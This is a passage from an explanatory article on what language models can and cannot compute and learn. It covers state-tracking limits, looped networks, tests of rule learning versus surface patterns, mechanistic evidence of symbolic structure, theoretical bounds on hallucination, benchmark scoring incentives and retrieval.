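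A later proof makes the result without the doubling a little less puzzling. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) showed that this version can do more than theorists had thought, partly because rounding numbers lets it follow some repeating patterns.

### Running the same layers again

A looped network that runs the same six layers ten times has the depth of a 60-layer network but the parameters of a six-layer one. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, and more when that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Each pass updates every position in the text, whereas each step of a chain of thought adds one token. A looped network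 could in principle use the pairwise method on the cups, with a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. But if the number of passes is fixed in advance, so is the depth, and the TC⁰ limit still applies.

The best-known examples are the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, both from 2025 and closely related to looped transformers. According to Chen and colleagues, they matched the leading systems of the time on reasoning tasks with far fewer parameters and much less training computation. Both were small networks trained on particular kinds of puzzle, so their scores are weak evidence of general language ability.

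A successor called HRM-Text comes closer to a language model. It has a billion parameters, cost about $1,500 to train, and performs about as well on reasoning tests as open models two to seven times its size. But its developers trained it on pairs of instructions and responses instead of ordinary text, and Chen and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell how much the loops contribute.

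Loops do less well in controlled comparisons. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that a looped network reasons about as well as an ordinary network of equal depth but is much worse at recalling memorised facts. This makes sense, because loops add steps but no extra room to store facts. In their own experiments, the network that needed 1.55 times less computation than a standard transformer gave each added pass its own parameters. When the passes shared parameters, the factor was 1.36. Both networks also rescaled the signal at certain points and added back the output of an earlier block. That change alone, with no extra passes, gave a factor of 1.25, so repeating the same layers added little. Sharing parameters is still useful when text is scarce, because it limits memorisation.

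Loops and recurrent layers make it harder to check how a model reached its answer. When a problem needs many steps, a standard transformer has to write down intermediate results, which people can read. But according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, the longest chain of hidden steps in a recurrent network grows in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to measure and publish this hidden depth, because some proposed designs that reason without text would greatly increase it.

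### Do models fail where the theory says they should?

The theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit and don't give the length at which a particular network will fail. If each round of the pairwise method took three layers, a 60-layer transformer could follow a million swaps, but real models fail far earlier. When Lee asked the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 to combine two rearrangements of five items without writing any steps, it got 3 out of 100 right and usually repeated the second rearrangement. With written steps, it got 96 right. Two rearrangements are too few for the TC⁰ limit to matter, so the model had evidently not learned to combine them without writing steps.

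Training experiments may show the same gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal trained small networks on increasingly long sequences and recorded how many layers each needed to reach 90% accuracy. When the task was to track rearrangements of five objects, transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, as the theory predicts. But they also needed more layers for an easier problem that constant-depth TC⁰ circuits can solve at any length. Either transformers are weaker than TC⁰ circuits or they have trouble learning the solution.

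StateBench, a benchmark from Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal's 2026 paper, has four levels of difficulty. Programs at the first level set each variable once. At the second level they can overwrite a variable with a new value, at the third they can change a variable using its old value, as in x = x + 5, and at the fourth they can swap variables. Only the fourth level lies outside TC⁰. Leading models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI did well on the first two levels but got worse on the other two as the programs grew longer. Open models did well only on the first level and failed completely on swaps. This was true even of open models with recurrent layers, which can represent a solution but had not learned it from ordinary text.

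Some of these failures have simpler causes. Lee repeated part of the test with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. On long programs of the x = x + 5 kind, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 17 of 30 and ran out of tokens on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol finished 28 but got only one right. With four times the token limit and more reasoning effort, it got four right. When it could write and run code, it solved 25, and on programs with swaps it went from none to 27. A loop in a computer program can run as many times as the problem requires, so a model that can write a correct one is no longer limited by its number of layers.

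Models differed widely on the room-swap documents when they had to reason in text alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents with 1,000 swaps, while four of the ten models solved none. Lee then asked seven models only to list who swapped with whom, 50 lines at a time, and had a small program apply the swaps. All seven solved every document, including the four models that had solved none alone. For Sonnet, the time fell from 136 seconds to 10 and the cost fell by 55%. Lee works for a company, Attractor Dynamics. The test used only five documents of each length, so small differences between models mean little, but the change from none to five in four models is stronger evidence.

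The language model was unnecessary here, however. Every line of the documents had the same form, so a simple text-matching program could solve them all. It took about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. A language model is more useful when people describe changes in their own words, but it is then harder to give the tracking program exact updates. On comments from software projects, a model Lee trained for this task identified the recorded change 69% of the time, compared with 61% for guesses based on how common each value was. On questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 95% alone and 86% with the tracking program.

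## Do language models learn rules or surface patterns?

A language model's score on familiar problems is weak evidence that it has learned a rule. Similarly, a child who has memorised the times tables up to 12 gets the same marks as one who can do long multiplication if the test stops at 12 × 12. A teacher has to ask for something like 13 × 17 to tell them apart. The evidence is stronger if the model also answers correctly on cases unlike its training examples, known as out-of-distribution cases, and if irrelevant changes, such as different names in a word problem, don't affect its answers.

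This standard is hard to apply. People who know how to do long multiplication still make mistakes, and more of them with longer numbers, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the rule. Companies also rarely disclose their training text, so outsiders often can't tell which test cases differ from it. Researchers work around this lack of disclosure by inventing facts, using unusual versions of familiar tasks, or training small networks on data they made themselves.

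### The tests of 2023 and 2024

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 and Llama models further training on sentences about invented people, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When they then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

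The training method explains this quite well. Training on the sentence raises the probability of the title after the name, but not the probability of the name after the title, because the name comes first. The models could make the inference, since they answered the reversed question when the sentence was in the prompt. The failure was in how training stored the fact, and Golovneva and colleagues reduced it in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) by also training on text in reverse order. People have a milder version of the same problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

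Multiplication is a purer test of whether a model has learned a rule. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. When they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it became almost perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones. Even wrong answers often had the right first and last digits, which are the easy ones. The last digit of 1,236 × 4,587 must be 2, because 6 × 7 = 42, and rounding gives a good guess at the first. The middle digits require sums and carries across several columns.

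Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, showed that the training method was a large part of the problem. They trained GPT-2 Small, a comparatively tiny network, to multiply by writing out the steps, then gradually removed them. The network learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing any steps, with up to 99% accuracy. This doesn't show that it would succeed with numbers of lengths it hadn't been trained on, which is the harder half of the standard.

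*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, tried to predict where language models would fail, given that they learn by predicting text. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of probable sentences correctly and only 13% of improbable ones. It was also much better at a shift of 13, which internet forums have long used to hide spoilers, than at a shift of 12. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to write out its reasoning, did much better in a 2024 follow-up, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable.

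In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how irrelevant changes to math problems affect models' scores. They turned 100 school word problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o's score fell by less than a point. Scores also varied between sets of 100 questions, which the paper treats as a sign of fragile reasoning. Some of that variation is chance, since a model that averages 80% can have a standard deviation of up to 4 points on 100 questions.

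Adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered scores even more. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. This kind of change lowered o1-preview's score by 17.5 points and that of the much smaller Phi-3-mini by about 65. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so the models may have learned to use every number they are given, even when one is irrelevant.

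All these numbers come from models that are now two or three years old. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) criticise today's large models but accept that they have "genuine reasoning depth" in mathematics and coding. They argue that the models generalise poorly in fields that lack the ready-made abstractions found in those two. The Debrief's *Large Language Models Rival Humans in Learning Logical Rules* reports that language models rivalled people in a Brown University study of inferring logical rules from examples. Dziri and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the same kind of problem gets longer. This still happens in the 2026 tests on tracing computer programs, but the best models now handle much longer problems before their accuracy falls.

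### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple returned to the question of length. They tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles whose size they could vary. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

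Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Supplying the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped.

A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so its length roughly doubles with each disk. Suppose that a model gets 99.5% of moves right, whatever the size of the puzzle, and never corrects a mistake:

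| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A steady, small error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, researchers at New York University saw the same thing when they asked reasoning models to follow formal grammar rules.

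Alex Lawsen made two other objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The first was that long solutions don't fit into the permitted output of 64,000 tokens. This is true of 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves, and models wrote a correct program to print those moves when Lawsen asked for one. But the models were already failing at ten disks, where the solution takes only some 10,000 tokens, at about ten tokens a move. The second objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen later described his paper as a joke that had gone viral and admitted mistakes in it, but the unsolvable puzzles were a real error in Apple's test.

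*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) reran the tests and supports parts of both sides. Models still stumbled at around eight disks when they could work through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so output length was not the whole problem. On solvable river crossings, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. But that many pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four, and then repeating a short routine gets everyone across, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. In Apple's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up to about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after about four in a river crossing that has an 11-move solution. Neither length nor impossibility explains this failure. Apple's explanation is that the Tower of Hanoi is much more common on the web.

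The results suggest that models can often state a rule that they can't reliably carry out by hand. The better models of 2026 carry out rules for much longer. The three that followed all of Lee's 1,000 room swaps in text carried out about as many steps as a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires. The Tower of Hanoi also requires choosing each move, so the tasks are not quite equivalent.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

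Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why, with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and the tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, totaling 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

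They then tested what the network would do with a new task and little data. Anyone who has learned Newton's law can use a few measurements of force to work out the rest. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and it predicted the others badly. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's formula is

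F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance doesn't appear at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's formula every time.

Part of the test may have been unfair, because the network may have had no way to infer the planets' masses. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path hardly depends on its mass, since heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. A planet's mass also makes its star wobble slightly, but Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the experiment recorded positions in steps of about 0.014 times that distance. This could explain some of the strange formulas, but it doesn't so easily explain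 the bad predictions within a single solar system, where the masses stay the same.

Tests on the board game Othello gave similar results without this difficulty. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move about 90% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then taught it small made-up tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position of the pieces. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.703 for treating identical positions alike, no better than an untrained network's 0.708. It scored 0.624 for telling different positions apart, while the untrained network scored 0.843. The researchers also trained networks of another design, Mamba, to reconstruct the board. These networks often got pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Predicting the next move requires only the legal moves, so the training did little to make the networks learn more than that.

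Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words. The network had to learn from examples which bins were close together, and it never learned this precisely enough to calculate a force that depends on distance.

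Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their networks then learned Kepler's solution. When the networks were given 100 earlier positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, compared with only about 0.9 for the force. When the networks were given only two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

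The reason is that two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough to apply Newton's law. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A network given only two positions has to compute that pull.

This is good evidence that a transformer can learn Newton's law from orbits, but the researchers chose to show it two positions because they already knew the form of the law. Networks that saw more positions made better predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so a developer who judged the networks by their predictions would have picked Kepler's solution. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the test that Vafa's network failed, because they measured what they could read from the network's activity,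 not how well it transferred to new tasks.

A chatbot's training text includes Newton's law in thousands of textbooks, so it doesn't need to discover the law. The orbit experiments are more relevant to whether a network can discover laws that nobody has written down yet.

### Symbols inside the networks

Researchers can also look inside a network while it applies a rule. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B sequences such as "lamp river lamp, cloud spoon cloud, tiger glass". The next word should be "tiger", because each group follows the pattern ABA. Other sequences used ABB. The words were random, so knowing which words tend to occur together didn't help, but the model still got 95% right.

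They traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer. Heads in early layers mark each word as an A or a B depending on which other word it matches. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next. Heads in later layers look up which word is the current A or B.

To test this account, Yang and colleagues made pairs of prompts in which the same word played the role of A in one and B in the other. Copying the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other role. Switching off the heads with the strongest effects soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas the researchers could remove nearly all the other heads in the same layers before this happened. The activity also carried some trace of the particular word, so the symbols were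 not entirely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models reason better about some subjects than others.

Tom McCoy of Yale University, who led the work on shift ciphers, has since found evidence of symbolic structure in larger tasks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a network represents everything as lists of numbers. If it simply added the lists for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". One solution, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, is to multiply each item by its role before adding. Suppose A is 1 and C is 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). The general formula is

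W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f stands for an item and each r for its role, ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.

Nobody builds this formula into a language model. McCoy and colleagues fitted it to the internal activity of several networks, replaced the activity with the formula's output, and checked whether the answers stayed the same. The replacement worked well on lists and sentences in seven language models. They also tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With the best choice of roles, the replacement lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on average.

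The researchers could also edit a single part. After they changed the role of "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS behaved as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90% of the time. Except in arithmetic, the formula mostly worked for combinations of item and role that the researchers had left out when fitting it. This is hard to explain if the network stores "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" as two unrelated facts.

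The researchers had to guess the roles in advance, and they chose tasks with a clear structure, so the result may not extend to looser kinds of reasoning. The structure they found in the model is also imperfect. A separate network trained to reconstruct complex sentences from a middle layer of GPT-OSS got 71% exactly right, compared with 96% when it used the cleaner version from the formula. McCoy and colleagues conclude that language models are approximately, but not exactly, symbol systems. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports McCoy's comparison with a pointillist painting, whose dots form a pattern only when seen from a distance.

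### When a network learns the rule

The evidence from inside the networks seems to contradict the failures. A model that represents items separately from their roles should easily handle a familiar word in a new role. But McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work by Kim and Linzen, in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of sentences often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce this separation only for combinations that occur in the training data.

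Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested what leads a language model to learn rules rather than surface patterns. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. Then they replaced the internal signal for one pattern with the signal for the other and counted how often the answer switched. A high "flip rate" means the network relies on an abstract representation of the rule.

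The flip rate was near zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. It also rose with the number of different words, from 5% with 100 words to close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the rate from 5% to 95%.

In one version, some words appeared only as A during training and others only as B, so a network could succeed by memorising which words were which. When this was true of every word, the networks still scored almost perfectly on ordinary test questions, but the flip rate dropped from 98% to nearly zero. Li and Webb then swapped the two groups of words. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed because the associations they had learned now led to the wrong answer. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed, even though every word had only one role in training. Presumably, networks are less likely to memorise each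 word's role when there are thousands of words.

Some networks also changed their method during training. With 50 or 100 words, they first learned a statistical shortcut that worked on new examples of the familiar kind. If training continued long after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply.

A plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps. This is evidence against the claim that a network needs built-in machinery for symbols before it can learn an abstract rule. However, the tasks were tiny, and the networks developed only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues found in Llama and applied the rule to new words in a different way.

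If large models behave similarly, one model could have learned a rule for one task and a shortcut for another. The web contains addition problems with all sorts of numbers, but far more messages with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. A mix of rules and shortcuts would fit the uneven abilities described in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, where skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at a similar one. The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calls the problem fundamental. Li and Webb's results suggest that more varied data can fix particular cases, but not that developers can supply enough variety for every case.

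### Which pattern?

Rules and surface patterns are both patterns, and they differ in how many cases they cover. A model that only matches patterns, as critics often describe language models, could therefore still learn rules. The pattern "this word is usually an A" fails as soon as someone swaps the words, while "the third word repeats the first" works even for words that never appeared in that role in the network's training data. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law are patterns too. Kepler's ellipses work for any planet orbiting a single star, but not for an apple or for a rocket with its engine running.

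The claim that a language model just matches patterns is informative when it specifies the pattern and a case where that pattern gives the wrong answer. For example, if GPT-4 favours probable sentences, it should make errors on improbable messages, and McCoy and colleagues found such errors. Without these details, the claim makes no particular prediction and is compatible with any result.

The kind of pattern also affects which remedy is likely to work. A model that can state the rule for the Tower of Hanoi but slips after 100 moves needs something to carry out the rule, such as a code interpreter, while a model that has learned which words are usually an A needs different training. Belova and colleagues propose explicitly mapping the concepts in a field and how they relate, then generating training exercises from these maps. The exercises could vary the names while keeping the relationships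 the same, roughly the kind of variety that helped Li and Webb's networks. For fields like medicine or law, someone would first have to write the relationships down correctly.

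## Invented facts, retrieval and learning after training

No rule connects a person's name to their birthday, so a language model can learn the date only if it appeared in the training text. If it didn't, the model often gives a date anyway. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood like this a hallucination.

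Text that begins "Adam Kalai was born on" nearly always continues with a date. A model can therefore lower its loss by giving dates a high probability, even if it doesn't favor the correct one. When a program draws one of these dates at random, the sentence reads as smoothly as a true one.

### Why true text still leads to false statements

Models repeat some of the web's many errors, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a model would make false statements even if every sentence in its training text were true. To prove this, they compared writing true statements with the seemingly easier task of recognising them.

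Any language model can classify statements as true or false. Suppose half the statements are true and drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are false and picked at random. The model classifies a statement as true if it gives the statement a probability above 1/F, where F is the number of possible false statements, and as false otherwise.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/F. The same statement makes up only 1/(2F) of the mixture, so the model writes it at least twice as often as the judge meets it. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model gives that statement too little probability. A well-calibrated model gives unlikely statements about as much probability in total as real text does. There are too few true statements to use up this probability, so most of it goes to false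 ones. Together, these facts give

error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − T/F − δ

where T is the number of true statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

If a birthday never appeared in the text, a model can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the judge rejects them all. It therefore misclassifies all the true statements but none of the false ones, an error rate of one half. The formula then gives a minimum of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random guess is wrong.

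### How many birthdays will be wrong

To find the error rate over all birthdays, we need to know how often a question is about someone the text never mentioned. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this. Suppose a text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people mentioned only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't mention that person. The next birthday should therefore be new about 20% of the time.

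Kalai and colleagues use this share, s, in a second bound. With 364 wrong dates per person and N statements in the text, a model's error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For a perfectly calibrated model, 100 million statements and s = 0.2, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. They also proved that some calibrated model would get no more than about 20.1% wrong, so this bound is close to the best possible. With a million statements, the minimum drops to 7.7% because the allowance for chance is larger. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, contains an earlier version of the result, without prompts or the option of declining to answer.

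The number of birthdays that appeared once in the training data indicates how many others are missing from it. The model may have memorised the ones that appeared once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The second bound applies to facts that follow no pattern, and it assumes that people ask about them as often as the text mentions them. It doesn't explain every hallucination. For example, invented references to books and articles are common, even though most publications appear on the web many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

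### Saying "I don't know"

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it predicts text poorly. The bound allows for this through δ, which measures miscalibration and is large for such a model. Pretraining reduces δ, since a badly calibrated model could lower its loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Later training doesn't have to preserve calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

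Chatbots still hallucinate after their later training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining to answer scores zero. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. Answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

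The 2026 paper tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on 4,326 factual questions. A model answered each question twice, compared its answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so it would have dropped in a ranking by accuracy. The same happened to models from Google, xAI and Anthropic. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the method improved every model's score. The version for tests with no penalty for wrong answers picked the better answer instead of declining.

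The experiment shows that a useful remedy can lower a model's score under ordinary scoring. It is weaker evidence that scoring is the main reason chatbots hallucinate, since companies also train and test their models in unpublished ways. The models were overconfident even when given the rules. With a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer and no double-checking, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

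### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue for a much stronger claim, that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. Their proof uses a diagonal argument. They number every possible language model and every possible question. They then define the right answer to question 1 as anything except model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as anything except the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Each model is therefore wrong on every question from its own number onwards, so model 7 is wrong on question 7 and all later questions.

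A model can't avoid this by replying "I don't know". A model that always gives that reply is also on the list, so from some point on the reply counts as wrong. Most people wouldn't call it a hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues don't. The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they treat this reply differently.

Xu and colleagues show that errors exist, but not that they are common. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that almost nobody asks. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others is wrong about once in a million times.

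Suzuki and colleagues proved that enough good training data can make the probability of error as small as we like, but the amount needed could be enormous. If the answers follow no pattern, the data have to cover nearly every question that people are likely to ask, and Kalai's bound applies to facts that are rare in the text.

The diagonal argument applies to every computer program, including hybrid systems, so it isn't a reason to prefer one design over another. Kalai's bound is more useful for choosing a design because it suggests two remedies: letting the system decline to answer, or giving it the missing fact.

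### Looking things up

Retrieval supplies missing facts by finding documents and putting them in the prompt. Lewis and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A program cuts a collection of documents into short passages. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program stores the lists in an index. The network converts each question in the same way. To compare a question with a passage, the program multiplies the numbers in the same position in each list and adds the results. If the question's list is (0.9, 0.1), a passage with the list (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.74 and one with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. The program puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

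Chatbots with web search do something similar, but the model writes its own search queries and can search again if the results are poor.

The search can fail to find the right passage, or find one that is false. Less obviously, the model can find a good source and misreport it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automatic judge read the sources to check whether they supported the claims. For programming, the judge instead looked for invented packages and functions.

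| Average hallucination rate | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search was good at preventing invented references. On the research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5% of Opus's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. This was partly because the search tools didn't let the models open PDF files from the links, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. In law, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search than without it.

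Mistakes also spread within a conversation, because the model's earlier text is part of its input. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later.

Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, and their judge agreed with human readers on only 88% of decisions about content, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The rates are far lower on easier material. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 with reasoning on short biographies in 2025, 3.7% of its claims were wrong without browsing and 1.0% with it.

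In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer about the invented ones. The researchers suspect that the training text mentions obscure items just enough to prompt a guess.

### What the newest models do when they don't know

The models in HalluHard came out in late 2025. Newer models know more, but they differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts in business, law, health and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, at 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it got about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the remaining 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't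 get right.

For two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the corresponding figure is 4%. A low figure doesn't by itself show that a model is knowledgeable, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer nearly everything. The next lowest figure, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model. But Gemini's result does show that a leading company can train a language model to guess much less without changing how it learns from text.

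Progress has been slower on invented software packages, which are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models, none of them among the very newest. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages these models mentioned didn't exist. The best model in a comparable 2024 test had a rate of 3.59%. A program can prevent this error by looking up each name in the official list of packages, much as a proof checker can reject an invalid step in mathematics, but no such list exists for most of what people ask about.

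### Learning from the prompt

Retrieval also helps with a second limit, which is that a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. A chatbot can discuss yesterday's news if someone puts it in the prompt, but the discussion doesn't change its parameters.

A model can learn a surprising amount within one conversation without any change to its parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Tanzer and colleagues tested this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023) by giving models materials on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google later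 reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole book at once, matched the person at translating into Kalamang.

The models may not have learned the grammar, though. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all the benefit came from the examples. A small translation network trained on those sentences did about as well as a large model given the book.

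The tests with reversed facts about invented composers showed that the prompt is in some ways a better place for a fact than the parameters. But the model has to reread the material each time, which costs money, and a prompt can't hold as much experience as an employee builds up.

### Memory outside the network

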